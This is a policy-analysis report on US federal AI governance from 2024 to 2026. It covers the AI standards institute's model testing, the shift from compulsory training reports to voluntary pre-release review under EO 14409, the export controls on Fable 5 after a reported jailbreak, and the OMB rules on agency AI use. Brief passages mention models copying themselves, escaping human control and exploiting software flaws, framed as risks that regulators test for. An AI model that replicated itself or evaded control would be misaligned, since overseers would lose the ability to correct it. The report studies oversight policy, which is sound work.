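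The pause was not complete, since the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments both came out in July. But in his letter, Khanna cites reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, which it was supposed to study under the Action Plan, and reports that it had removed documents about its agreements with companies.

The institute still publishes methods, but it has mostly stopped reporting results on particular models, which would let outsiders check whether the testing is any good. By November the Associated Press was reporting, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the institute had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad, because the institute has since published practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. In early December NIST was also inviting comments, until 22 February 2027, on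 its draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model helps a person do something they could not otherwise do.

### Directors

Normal turnover after an election could explain Kelly's departure in early 2025, but not the events of 2026. In April the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, who left after four days. Goldman reports that unnamed officials said nobody had told them of the appointment. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites The Hill as reporting that the White House forced Burns out because of his ties to Anthropic. Both accounts may be true. The administration was in open conflict with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose.

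Chris Fall replaced him at the end of April. Fall had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term and then a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. He resigned on 20 July, and Commerce gave no reason. PYMNTS notes a report that the job was always meant to be temporary, but Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House had removed Fall too. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while continuing to run NIST, and the institute still had no permanent director in November.

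### Budget

Published figures for the institute's budget run from $10 million to $55 million, mostly because they measure different things.

- **$10 million** is the annual appropriation, the figure the Associated Press uses. It is about an eighth of what the British institute gets.
- **$15 million** is IFP's estimate of the money available in fiscal year 2026. It adds half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which the institute is spending over two years.
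- **$55 million**, which Goldman mentions, is for NIST's AI research and measurement as a whole.
- **$27 million** is what the administration requested for fiscal year 2027.

Congress set aside up to $10 million to establish the institute in 2024, and the appropriation has barely changed since, while the list of tasks has grown. IFP estimates that the institute would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and leave many secondary tasks undone, and $84 million to carry out everything in the Action Plan. IFP wants the government to spend more, so its estimates may be high, but it based them on staffing at comparable institutes and published the calculations. The administration has requested slightly more than IFP's lower figure, which suggests that officials also consider the present budget too small.

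### Who wants to keep it

Few of Biden's AI measures have drawn such broad support. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican whose bill would put the institute into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. Sexton (2026) calls for the same amount in *Check Before Launch*, written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, and points out that the conservative America First Policy Institute agrees. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to strengthen the institute.

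The supporters do not all want the same kind of institute. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the Office of Senator Ted Budd, reproduces a letter in which the North Carolina Republican praised CAISI for exposing weaknesses in Chinese models and helping American companies. Sexton wants testing to be compulsory, with the power to keep unsafe models off the market. Lutnick had promised the opposite. They can all agree on a small, voluntary testing body partly because it has not had to settle that disagreement. Their support has so far brought it little money and no permanent director.

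### A working institute or a shell

When Lutnick announced the new name, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025) thought the renaming marked a real shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

Up to May 2026, the evidence on testing favoured MacKenzie's argument. The institute completed dozens of evaluations and persuaded three more companies to share unreleased models, which a shell would not have done. Inertia can't explain its survival, because officials rewrote its mandate, renegotiated the old agreements and signed new ones. The office was also an easy target because it had "safety" in its name and no statute behind it, so its survival is more significant than that of most policies. The evidence is still limited, because officials would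 have reason to keep a cheap, voluntary programme that the industry likes even if its tests were mediocre.

Comparing the two mandates shows that Carvao was right about priorities. In the report's terms, the testing was *kept* and the range of risks was *narrowed*, although the institute now also studies foreign models.

The argument that the institute is a shell relies almost entirely on events since June 2026. These include the pause in publishing and the empty director's post. The White House also did not name CAISI among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The government seems to have bypassed the institute again when it took its most drastic action against a frontier model, using export controls on 12 June to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. According to Sexton, the government acted after another company reported a jailbreak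 to officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. It later lifted the restrictions without explaining why.

This shows that the institute now says much less publicly and has probably lost some of its influence, but not that it has stopped testing. Nobody outside government can tell whether it is still testing at the pace it had reached by May, because it no longer releases the results that would show this.

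Its independence was also in doubt by November. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president might finally get the institute more money.

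## From compulsory reporting to voluntary review before release

Developers have always been free to refuse when the federal institute asks to test their models, but EO 14110 required many of them to tell the Commerce Department what they were training and what their own safety tests had found. Trump ended that requirement on his first day in office. A little over 16 months later, he signed an order asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release.

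### What developers had to report

Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply the national defence. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including to study what industry can produce. Commerce exercises this power through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls.

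On 26 January 2024 BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the models in question. It then proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports in a draft rule published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. BIS therefore used the reporting requirement at least once, but the quarterly reports never began.

Three thresholds determined who had to report:

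- **Large models:** a training run of more than 10^26 computational operations, such as additions and multiplications.
- **Biological models:** a run of more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth as many, on data made up mainly of biological sequences. BIS planned a separate survey for these.
- **Computing clusters:** a group of machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second.

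A cluster exactly at the cluster threshold, working at its theoretical maximum, would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to reach the threshold for a large model. Real clusters are slower, so they would take longer. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, and that answering its questions would take them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

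Under the draft rule, a company would have had to email BIS every quarter if it was carrying out such a run, acquiring such a cluster, or planning to do either within six months. BIS would have replied with questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The questions would have covered the training, how the company secured it, and who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). BIS also wanted the results of any red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for harmful behaviour. It wanted to know whether a model could copy itself, influence events, find and exploit software flaws, or help people make biological weapons.

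The rule would only have required companies to report information. They would have handed over test results but not the models, and BIS would have had no power under the rule to delay a release. The companies' answers would also have stayed secret, because the Act forbids publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence.

### Foreign customers of American cloud services

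A foreign company that rented American computers could have trained a large model without owning a cluster or being subject to the reporting duty. The Bureau of Industry and Security had addressed this in an earlier proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published that January. The proposal would have required American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of their foreign customers and, as Robusto explains, to report any who tried to train a large AI model on their machines.

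The identity checks were originally Trump's idea. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, he used emergency powers to order Commerce to write rules for them, as a defence against foreign hackers. The order, available on govinfo, listed the records providers would have to keep, including a customer's name, address, national identification number and means of payment. Biden added the reports on AI training through EO 14110. When Trump revoked EO 14110, he removed the order behind those reports, but his 2021 order for the identity checks remained in place.

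### Objections and present status

The main legal objection to the reporting duty was that Biden was misapplying the Defense Production Act, a law about defence supply. Some Republicans in Congress held this view, according to Robusto, who doubted in January 2025 that the rule would survive unchanged.

BIS had tried to answer this in the draft rule, arguing that manufacturers were already building AI into aircraft, tanks, signals intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software, so the government had to know whether the best models would be available, reliable and secure. But in the same document, BIS described its usual surveys under the Act as covering matters such as employment, supply chains and financial performance, which supports the critics. A standing duty to report on whether a model can copy itself looks more like safety regulation than a study of industrial capacity. Still, the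 wording of section 705 is very broad, and an enemy's ability to turn an American model into a weapon is plainly a defence matter. The rule never took effect, so the dispute remained unresolved.

Others objected to the threshold. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) criticised using computation to decide who must report. The Foreign Policy Research Institute had already warned that this trigger might not last.

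Neither proposal was final when Biden left office, and Trump's freeze on pending regulations stopped both. The AGORA archive lists AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) and the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* as proposed but not finalised, though it collected the texts in November 2024 and March 2025. There is no sign that BIS has finished either rule since, and both seem to have lapsed in practice, though they remain formally unfinished.

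The 2024 cloud proposal was *dropped*, but the part of it aimed at China was *revived* in another form in November 2026, through export law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau wanted to stop such companies from renting, in third countries, the chips they cannot buy. The rule gives data centres a strong reason to find out who their customers are and where the parent companies are based, but it does not require them to verify every foreign customer, and nobody has to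 report what the customers are training.

### Mythos and the order of June 2026

Trump did not replace the reporting duty for more than a year. Then, in April 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find very complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), Anthropic said it had found thousands of vulnerabilities. The company gave selected users access through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model to the public.

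*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that some people dismissed this as a publicity stunt. But the White House took it seriously enough to draft an executive order. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a leaked copy from May. Under the draft, companies would voluntarily have given the government access to frontier models up to 90 days before wider release. Trump called off the signing at the last minute, telling reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Several prominent technology executives had reportedly objected.

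He signed a weaker version, EO 14409, on 2 June. The main change was to cut the 90 days to 30. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review in several steps:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber tasks.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
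3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have a model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

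Under section 3(c), none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Developers can decline to take part, and the order contains no penalty for declining.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the scheme could fail. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Agencies also have to pay for the work out of existing budgets. Companies that take part may face probing questions about their models' design, training data and red-teaming. BIS had wanted to ask about some of the same topics.

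### The restriction on Fable 5

Within days, the administration showed that it could act without companies' consent. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos but meant for general use. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to order the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to RUSI, the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

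The restriction on foreigners took effect immediately. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone worldwide, including Americans.

The two sides had disagreed about how serious a jailbreak was. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that many AI and cybersecurity specialists were unconvinced, or at least confused, and questioned what made these two models uniquely risky.

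Commerce eased its restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but kept the restriction on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. Users got both models back the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, but says it was unclear what Anthropic had changed.

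OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. The administration cleared a broad launch about 12 days later. Neither company liked the arrangement. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls for a transparent process set out in statute, and that OpenAI argues this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default".

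### A framework that only participants can read

EO 14409 gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. They finished on time, and a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia attended a meeting at the White House the next day. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that several of them had not seen the details beforehand. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that those at the meeting still agreed to the arrangement.

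The administration decided not to publish the framework. Under the order, the tests are classified, and officials share the results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Trump did not classify the framework, and many observers had expected to read it, but a White House official told Axios that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Smaller developers were unhappy because a company outside the process cannot easily judge whether to join or whether its next model will be covered. Senate Democrats complained that governance was unpredictable (Gioino, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, 2026).

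In mid-October the framework was still secret. Adam Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A few days earlier, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) had criticised the NSA's double role. Its director sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The article proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Neither change would require revealing the classified tests.

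### The old and new schemes compared

| | Reporting under EO 14110 | Review under EO 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Trigger | Computation used in training, or size of a cluster | Cyber ability, measured by classified tests |
| Main agency | Commerce Department | NSA |
| What the government receives | Written answers and the company's test results | Access to the model |
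| Timing | Quarterly, covering plans six months ahead | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Main dangers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence operations, self-replication | Cyberattacks |
| Open to the public | Thresholds and subjects of the questions, but not the answers | The order, but not the threshold or the framework |

Neither trigger is clearly better. A company can estimate its computation before training begins, so BIS would have had early warning and every developer would have known whether the duty applied. But a model could be dangerous even if it was trained below the threshold, and some models above it might be safe. Tests of ability measure the danger more directly, at least for the abilities they cover. They are harder to apply in advance because they require a working model, and because of the secrecy, a developer must ask the NSA whether its model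 is covered.

The move from BIS to the NSA has a similar trade-off. The NSA knows far more than BIS about cyberattacks and can compare a model's capabilities with classified methods. But it has less reason to look at biological weapons or at models escaping human control, and section 3 doesn't direct it to. CAISI still works on some of these risks through its voluntary agreements.

Biden's scheme was more open, though not by as much as the word "reporting" suggests. The public would have known the rules but learned almost nothing about any particular model.

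### Is it licensing in practice?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Conner makes the fullest case that the review system amounts to licensing. He concedes that no single step does, but argues that the export controls on Fable 5, the delay to GPT-5.6 and the later permission to launch it together meant that the government was deciding when companies could release models and who could use them first. In his view, the treatment of Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer. He also worries that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other.

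In response, the administration cites section 3(c), which denies any licensing power, and describes the Fable 5 case as a response to one company's recklessness. Conner calls the export controls "a stark contradiction" of the order. That goes too far legally, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including the one Lutnick used. But those powers also make the administration's assurance much less valuable to developers, who can still lose access to the market under export law.

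A licence normally means that a company needs permission before it acts. Fable 5 did not fit this at first, because Anthropic released it without permission and the government intervened afterwards. Once Commerce had imposed the controls, Anthropic did need permission, and Lutnick used the word "approve" for what followed. GPT-5.6 is closer to ordinary licensing, because OpenAI had a launch ready, held it back when asked, and went ahead when officials agreed. OpenAI may have complied partly because it feared the same treatment as Anthropic, as Conner suspects, or because it wanted good relations with a large customer. No public evidence settles which.

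So the charge is largely right about the weeks from 12 June to 8 July, but it is much harder to say whether it has been right since August. Both cases came before the framework was finished, and they involved only two companies. Semafor reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way, which could mean anything from routine testing to continued approval of each release. The administration could answer much of the criticism by publishing the framework.

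Formal licensing would in some ways be easier on developers, because it would normally come with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. Anthropic had none of these in June. Conner accepts some government control of frontier models, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure and court review. Some bills now before Congress attempt something similar.

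### A revival or a new measure?

The reporting duty was dropped, and EO 14409 is a new measure that serves part of the same purpose. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of its tasks resemble those in EO 14110, and both presidents wanted officials to learn about dangerous models early. But Trump made participation voluntary, replaced the trigger and the agency, and asked for the model instead of a report about it. His order is much closer to the federal institute's voluntary testing, which had continued throughout.

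The change of government explains why the reporting duty ended, but not why the government wanted early access to models in 2026, when the same president was still in office. The best explanation for that is Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April. The White House had a draft order by May, and the order deals almost entirely with the kind of ability that had made Mythos alarming. Politics had more influence on the form of the review. Trump had promised to remove burdens on developers, which made a compulsory scheme awkward, and objections from technology executives probably helped reduce the 90 days to 30.

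Nobody can know what a Harris administration would have done about Mythos. If the reporting rule had been in force, BIS might have received Anthropic's red-teaming results before April, provided that training the model took more than 10^26 operations. But BIS would still have had no access to the model and no power under the rule to block its release, so Harris too might have wanted something stronger.

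This supports Biden's aim more than his method. Within about two months of the Mythos preview, the administration that had scrapped the reporting duty found that it needed a way to examine such models early. The review it designed used neither the Defense Production Act nor a computing threshold.

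## Rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, and civil rights protections

Biden also set rules for the government's own use of AI. Federal agencies use software to flag suspicious benefit claims, help read medical scans and match faces to photographs, and a mistake can deprive someone of income or liberty. OMB, under its director, Shalanda Young, wrote the rules in two memoranda. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024) covered how agencies use AI, and *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* (M-24-18, 2024) covered how they buy it.

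On 3 April 2025, ten days after the deadline in EO 14179, OMB replaced both with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*. None of the four memos applies to national security systems, which have separate rules.

The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* claimed the new policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration". Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The texts of the policies mostly support Brookings, although some of the cuts matter a great deal to the people affected.

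### The memoranda compared

| | M-24-10 (Biden) | M-25-21 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | One in every agency within 60 days | Same, with a slightly lower minimum grade in smaller agencies |
| Public inventory of AI uses | Every year | Every year |
| Uses that need safeguards | "Rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Who can decide that a listed use doesn't qualify | Only the chief AI officer, after a written risk assessment | An "appropriate" official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
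| Minimum safeguards | Nine, plus six more for rights-impacting uses | Seven |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Waivers | If a safeguard would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Same |
| Deadline to comply or stop | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Telling people that AI contributed to a decision against them | Required | Absent |
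| Choosing a human instead | Required where practicable | Only in pilots, where possible |

A chief AI officer coordinates an agency's use of AI, keeps its AI inventory and checks that the agency follows the rules. Biden had created the post through EO 14110, so OMB could have let it lapse when Trump revoked the order, but OMB kept the post and changed its duties. Young had told the officers to promote equity and inclusion in how their agencies governed AI, while the first duty on the new list is to promote "responsible AI innovation and adoption".

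OMB had less choice about the inventories, which survived mainly because a statute requires them. Trump himself introduced them in December 2020, and Congress later wrote them into the Advancing American AI Act.

Both administrations define the riskier uses in almost the same way. The AI's output must be "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Both also list uses presumed to qualify, but Biden's two lists had 28 entries and Trump's single list has 15. The new list omits election systems, emotion detection, student monitoring and child custody decisions. Some of these could still qualify under the general definition, which covers effects on several areas, including access to education.

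The presumption's new wording may matter more than the shorter list. Under M-24-10, a listed use was presumed to qualify if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. Under M-25-21, the presumption applies only if the AI is already a principal basis for the decision. OMB adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a high-impact process without being high-impact itself, if officials don't base their decisions mainly on its output.

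The safeguards in the two memoranda overlap heavily. Both require agencies to test a system before using it, assess its likely effects, get an independent review, monitor the system, train its operators, keep humans responsible, offer appeals and take feedback. Agencies must stop using a system that doesn't comply. The later memorandum also requires a cost analysis and a signature from the person who accepts the risk.

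The waiver rules hardly changed. Only an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver, which must apply to a specific system and include written reasons. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary of it.

M-25-22 repeats much of M-24-18's guidance on purchasing. Both tell agencies to avoid depending on a single supplier and, where practicable, to tell vendors when they plan a risky use. M-25-22 also requires contracts to bar vendors from training public or commercial AI on non-public government data without the agency's consent, and it tells agencies to buy American AI where the law allows. Young had ordered agencies to bring existing contracts for risky uses into compliance by 1 December 2024, but M-25-22 lets an existing contract stay as it is until the agency renews or extends it.

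The administration made the changes mainly to speed up agencies' adoption of AI. In a statement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) partly supports this view. Based partly on interviews with federal technologists, it lists procurement and a risk-averse culture among the obstacles. It also lists a shortage of skilled staff, which the administration worsened by cutting the workforce, and low public trust, which fewer safeguards are unlikely to improve.

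### A benefits-fraud system under both sets of rules

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits uses a model to score claims for likely fraud. An investigator reviews high-scoring claims and decides whether to stop payment. Tests show that the model wrongly flags 2% of honest younger claimants and 6% of honest older ones.

Under Biden's rules, the system would almost certainly have counted as rights-impacting, because fraud detection was on the list and the scores significantly influence who loses money. The agency would have had to look for differences in accuracy between groups, so it should have found the gap between 2% and 6%. It would then have had to reduce any gap that led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or that made the outcome less equitable. The agency would not have had to consult the people it was investigating, but Young suggested asking civil society groups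 or outside experts instead. A claimant whose payments stopped would have received a notice that AI had contributed to the decision, though the agency could have delayed the notice during an active criminal investigation. The claimant could have asked for a human review but could not have opted out of the screening, because M-24-10 exempted systems used solely to detect fraud from the opt-out requirement.

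Fraud detection is on Trump's list too, but the agency can now argue that the investigator's judgement, not the score, is the principal basis for stopping payment. That argument might fail, since OMB says human oversight doesn't by itself take a system out of the category. If it succeeds, none of the seven safeguards is compulsory. The safeguards also don't apply during a small pilot.

If the system counts as high-impact, the agency must test it, assess its effects on civil rights and plan how to reduce unlawful discrimination. Nothing explicitly requires it to compare error rates between age groups, or to narrow a gap that is unfair but lawful. The claimant still has a right to human review "when appropriate". Other laws may require the agency to explain why it stopped the payments, but M-25-21 doesn't require it to mention the model, and a claimant who doesn't know about the score would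 struggle to argue that it was wrong.

### Five agreements and two disagreements

Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*, found that the Biden and Trump memoranda agreed on five things:

1. The government should identify high-impact systems, partly by listing uses that it presumes to qualify.
2. Agencies need clear lines of responsibility, including chief AI officers and a council that brings them together.
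3. An agency may not use a high-impact system until protections are in place.
4. Those protections should include specific practices, such as testing, impact assessments, monitoring and appeals.
5. The public should be able to see an inventory of the government's AI uses.

Friedler and Selbst found two disagreements between the administrations. Biden required agencies to correct inequities that went beyond unlawful discrimination and to notify affected people. Trump's officials dropped both requirements. Friedler and Selbst see the loss of notice as a turn from individual rights towards managing risk, which they say is a global trend in AI regulation.

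Friedler helped write the Biden administration's policies on government AI and might be expected to stress what was lost, which makes her finding of broad agreement more convincing. But the comparison counts some clauses as agreement even though Trump's versions are weaker. For example, both memoranda require public consultation, but Biden's told agencies to consult affected communities, while Trump's only requires them to offer a way to send feedback, where appropriate. The exemption for pilots and the narrower presumption could also determine whether any protections apply to a system.

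OMB *kept* the chief AI officers, the inventories and the waiver process. It *rewrote* and *narrowed* the minimum safeguards and the purchasing rules, and *dropped* the notices and the wider equity duties. Officials rewrote both memoranda, so inertia can't explain what survived. Statutes explain why OMB kept some provisions, but not why it kept the chief AI officers.

### Whether agencies follow the rules

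The 2025 inventory was the first under the new rules. It was due in December 2025, but a 43-day government shutdown delayed its public release to late January 2026. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allowed agencies to report 20 common uses, such as drafting documents and writing code, as a group instead of one by one. Agencies could not withhold a use merely to avoid embarrassment or to hide a violation of the law.

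In total, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, 69% more than in 2024. Some of the growth came from better reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* notes that NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, mostly because the agency started including research projects.

The share of uses in the riskier category fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, although their number rose from 351 to 445. NASA accounts for part of the fall because it reported only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had 215 of the 445, according to Government Executive (2026).

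To test whether agencies had relabelled their systems, Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both years. Of the uses agencies flagged under Biden, 175 (85%) kept the flag under Trump. The other 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help the FBI sort threats. In more than half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained the flag. So most of the category survived in practice, but the new wording lets agencies exclude some sensitive systems.

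In another 110 cases, agencies said a use was on the high-impact list but didn't meet the definition. Friedler told FedScoop that the phrase "principal basis" could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She would rather ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is much easier to answer. Her criticism also applies to Biden's policy, whose definitions used the same phrase.

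The real test came on 3 April 2026, when agencies had to comply or switch systems off. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened when its reporters contacted 28 agencies:

- The VA filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It moved four others back to development or retired them.
- The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short.
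- NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its own inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review.
- The Energy Department relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, which exempted them.
- The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation had not posted updated inventories.

The deadline changed what some agencies did. The gaps are more worrying at Homeland Security and Justice, because their systems can affect people's liberty. One of Homeland Security's high-impact uses is Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents identify someone by taking a photo and searching a database. The department had been working under a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology was impatient with agencies that were behind, because they had been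 working on similar requirements since March 2024.

Later that month, Brookings reported that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Outsiders can't check whether an agency did the test or the assessment if the field is blank, though a blank field doesn't prove that the agency skipped it. Reporting was also incomplete under the previous administration. GAO audited the inventories for 2022 and found complete information from only five of 20 agencies.

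Agencies have granted few waivers from the safeguards. The Energy Department granted one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though it didn't class the tool as high-impact. Waivers may be rare because the safeguards are easy to meet, or because relabelling a system as not high-impact is easier than publicly justifying a waiver.

An August 2026 memorandum from the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, shows how the high-impact category could shrink further without any change to M-25-21. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the office advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact. OMB's list includes pre-employment screening, but only where the AI is a principal basis for the decision. Under Biden's wording, a tool that significantly influenced who got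 hired would have been presumed to qualify.

Even full compliance would leave some risks uncovered. GAO's *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (March 2026) found that OMB's guidance did not fully address privacy. Experts GAO consulted warned, among other things, that AI can reveal personal information contained in raw data.

### Civil rights, worker and misinformation measures

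Much less survived of the rest of Biden's civil rights programme than of the rules for agencies. Under EO 14110, the Labor Department had written principles for employers on AI and workers' well-being. Young encouraged agencies to draw on them, along with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The matching passage in M-25-21 mentions none of the three.

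Guidance for private employers disappeared quickly. In late January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against discrimination at work, removed its guides to AI in hiring from its website. The guides predated EO 14110, so revoking the order didn't require their removal. The Labor Department's 2024 guidance on hiring software for federal contractors rested largely on a 1965 order against discrimination by contractors, which Trump revoked on 21 January 2025. The Civil Rights Act still binds employers, but they have less official guidance on how to apply it to software.

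On 23 April 2025, Trump made a larger change by ordering agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. Under this doctrine, a practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group without good reason, even if nobody intended to discriminate. Trump argued that the doctrine pushes employers to take race into account and so undermines equal treatment. Friedler and Selbst call the administration's position "clearly contrary to existing law" and point out that disparate impact is especially important for AI. A model can disadvantage a group because of patterns in its data, even if nobody intended it to.

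The order also weakened M-25-21, issued less than three weeks earlier. The memorandum still directs agencies to reduce "unlawful discrimination", but the administration now reads that phrase much more narrowly. In the fraud example, officials would be less likely to treat the gap between 2% and 6% as a legal problem.

At least one department now uses AI to help remove diversity programmes. FedScoop found two tools in the Department of Health and Human Services' inventory that look for job descriptions and grants conflicting with Trump's orders on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

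The AI Action Plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing AI risks published in January 2023. The Plan set no deadline, and it is unclear whether NIST has made the edits. Organisations can keep using the 2023 version even if it has.

Biden's approach to misinformation also extended to federal purchasing. Young encouraged agencies to buy generative AI that can reliably label its output as AI-made, but the purchasing recommendations in M-25-21 omit that advice. The new administration's Action Plan still addresses faked content, proposing work at NIST on a voluntary benchmark for detecting deepfakes offered as evidence in court.

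### The order against "woke AI"

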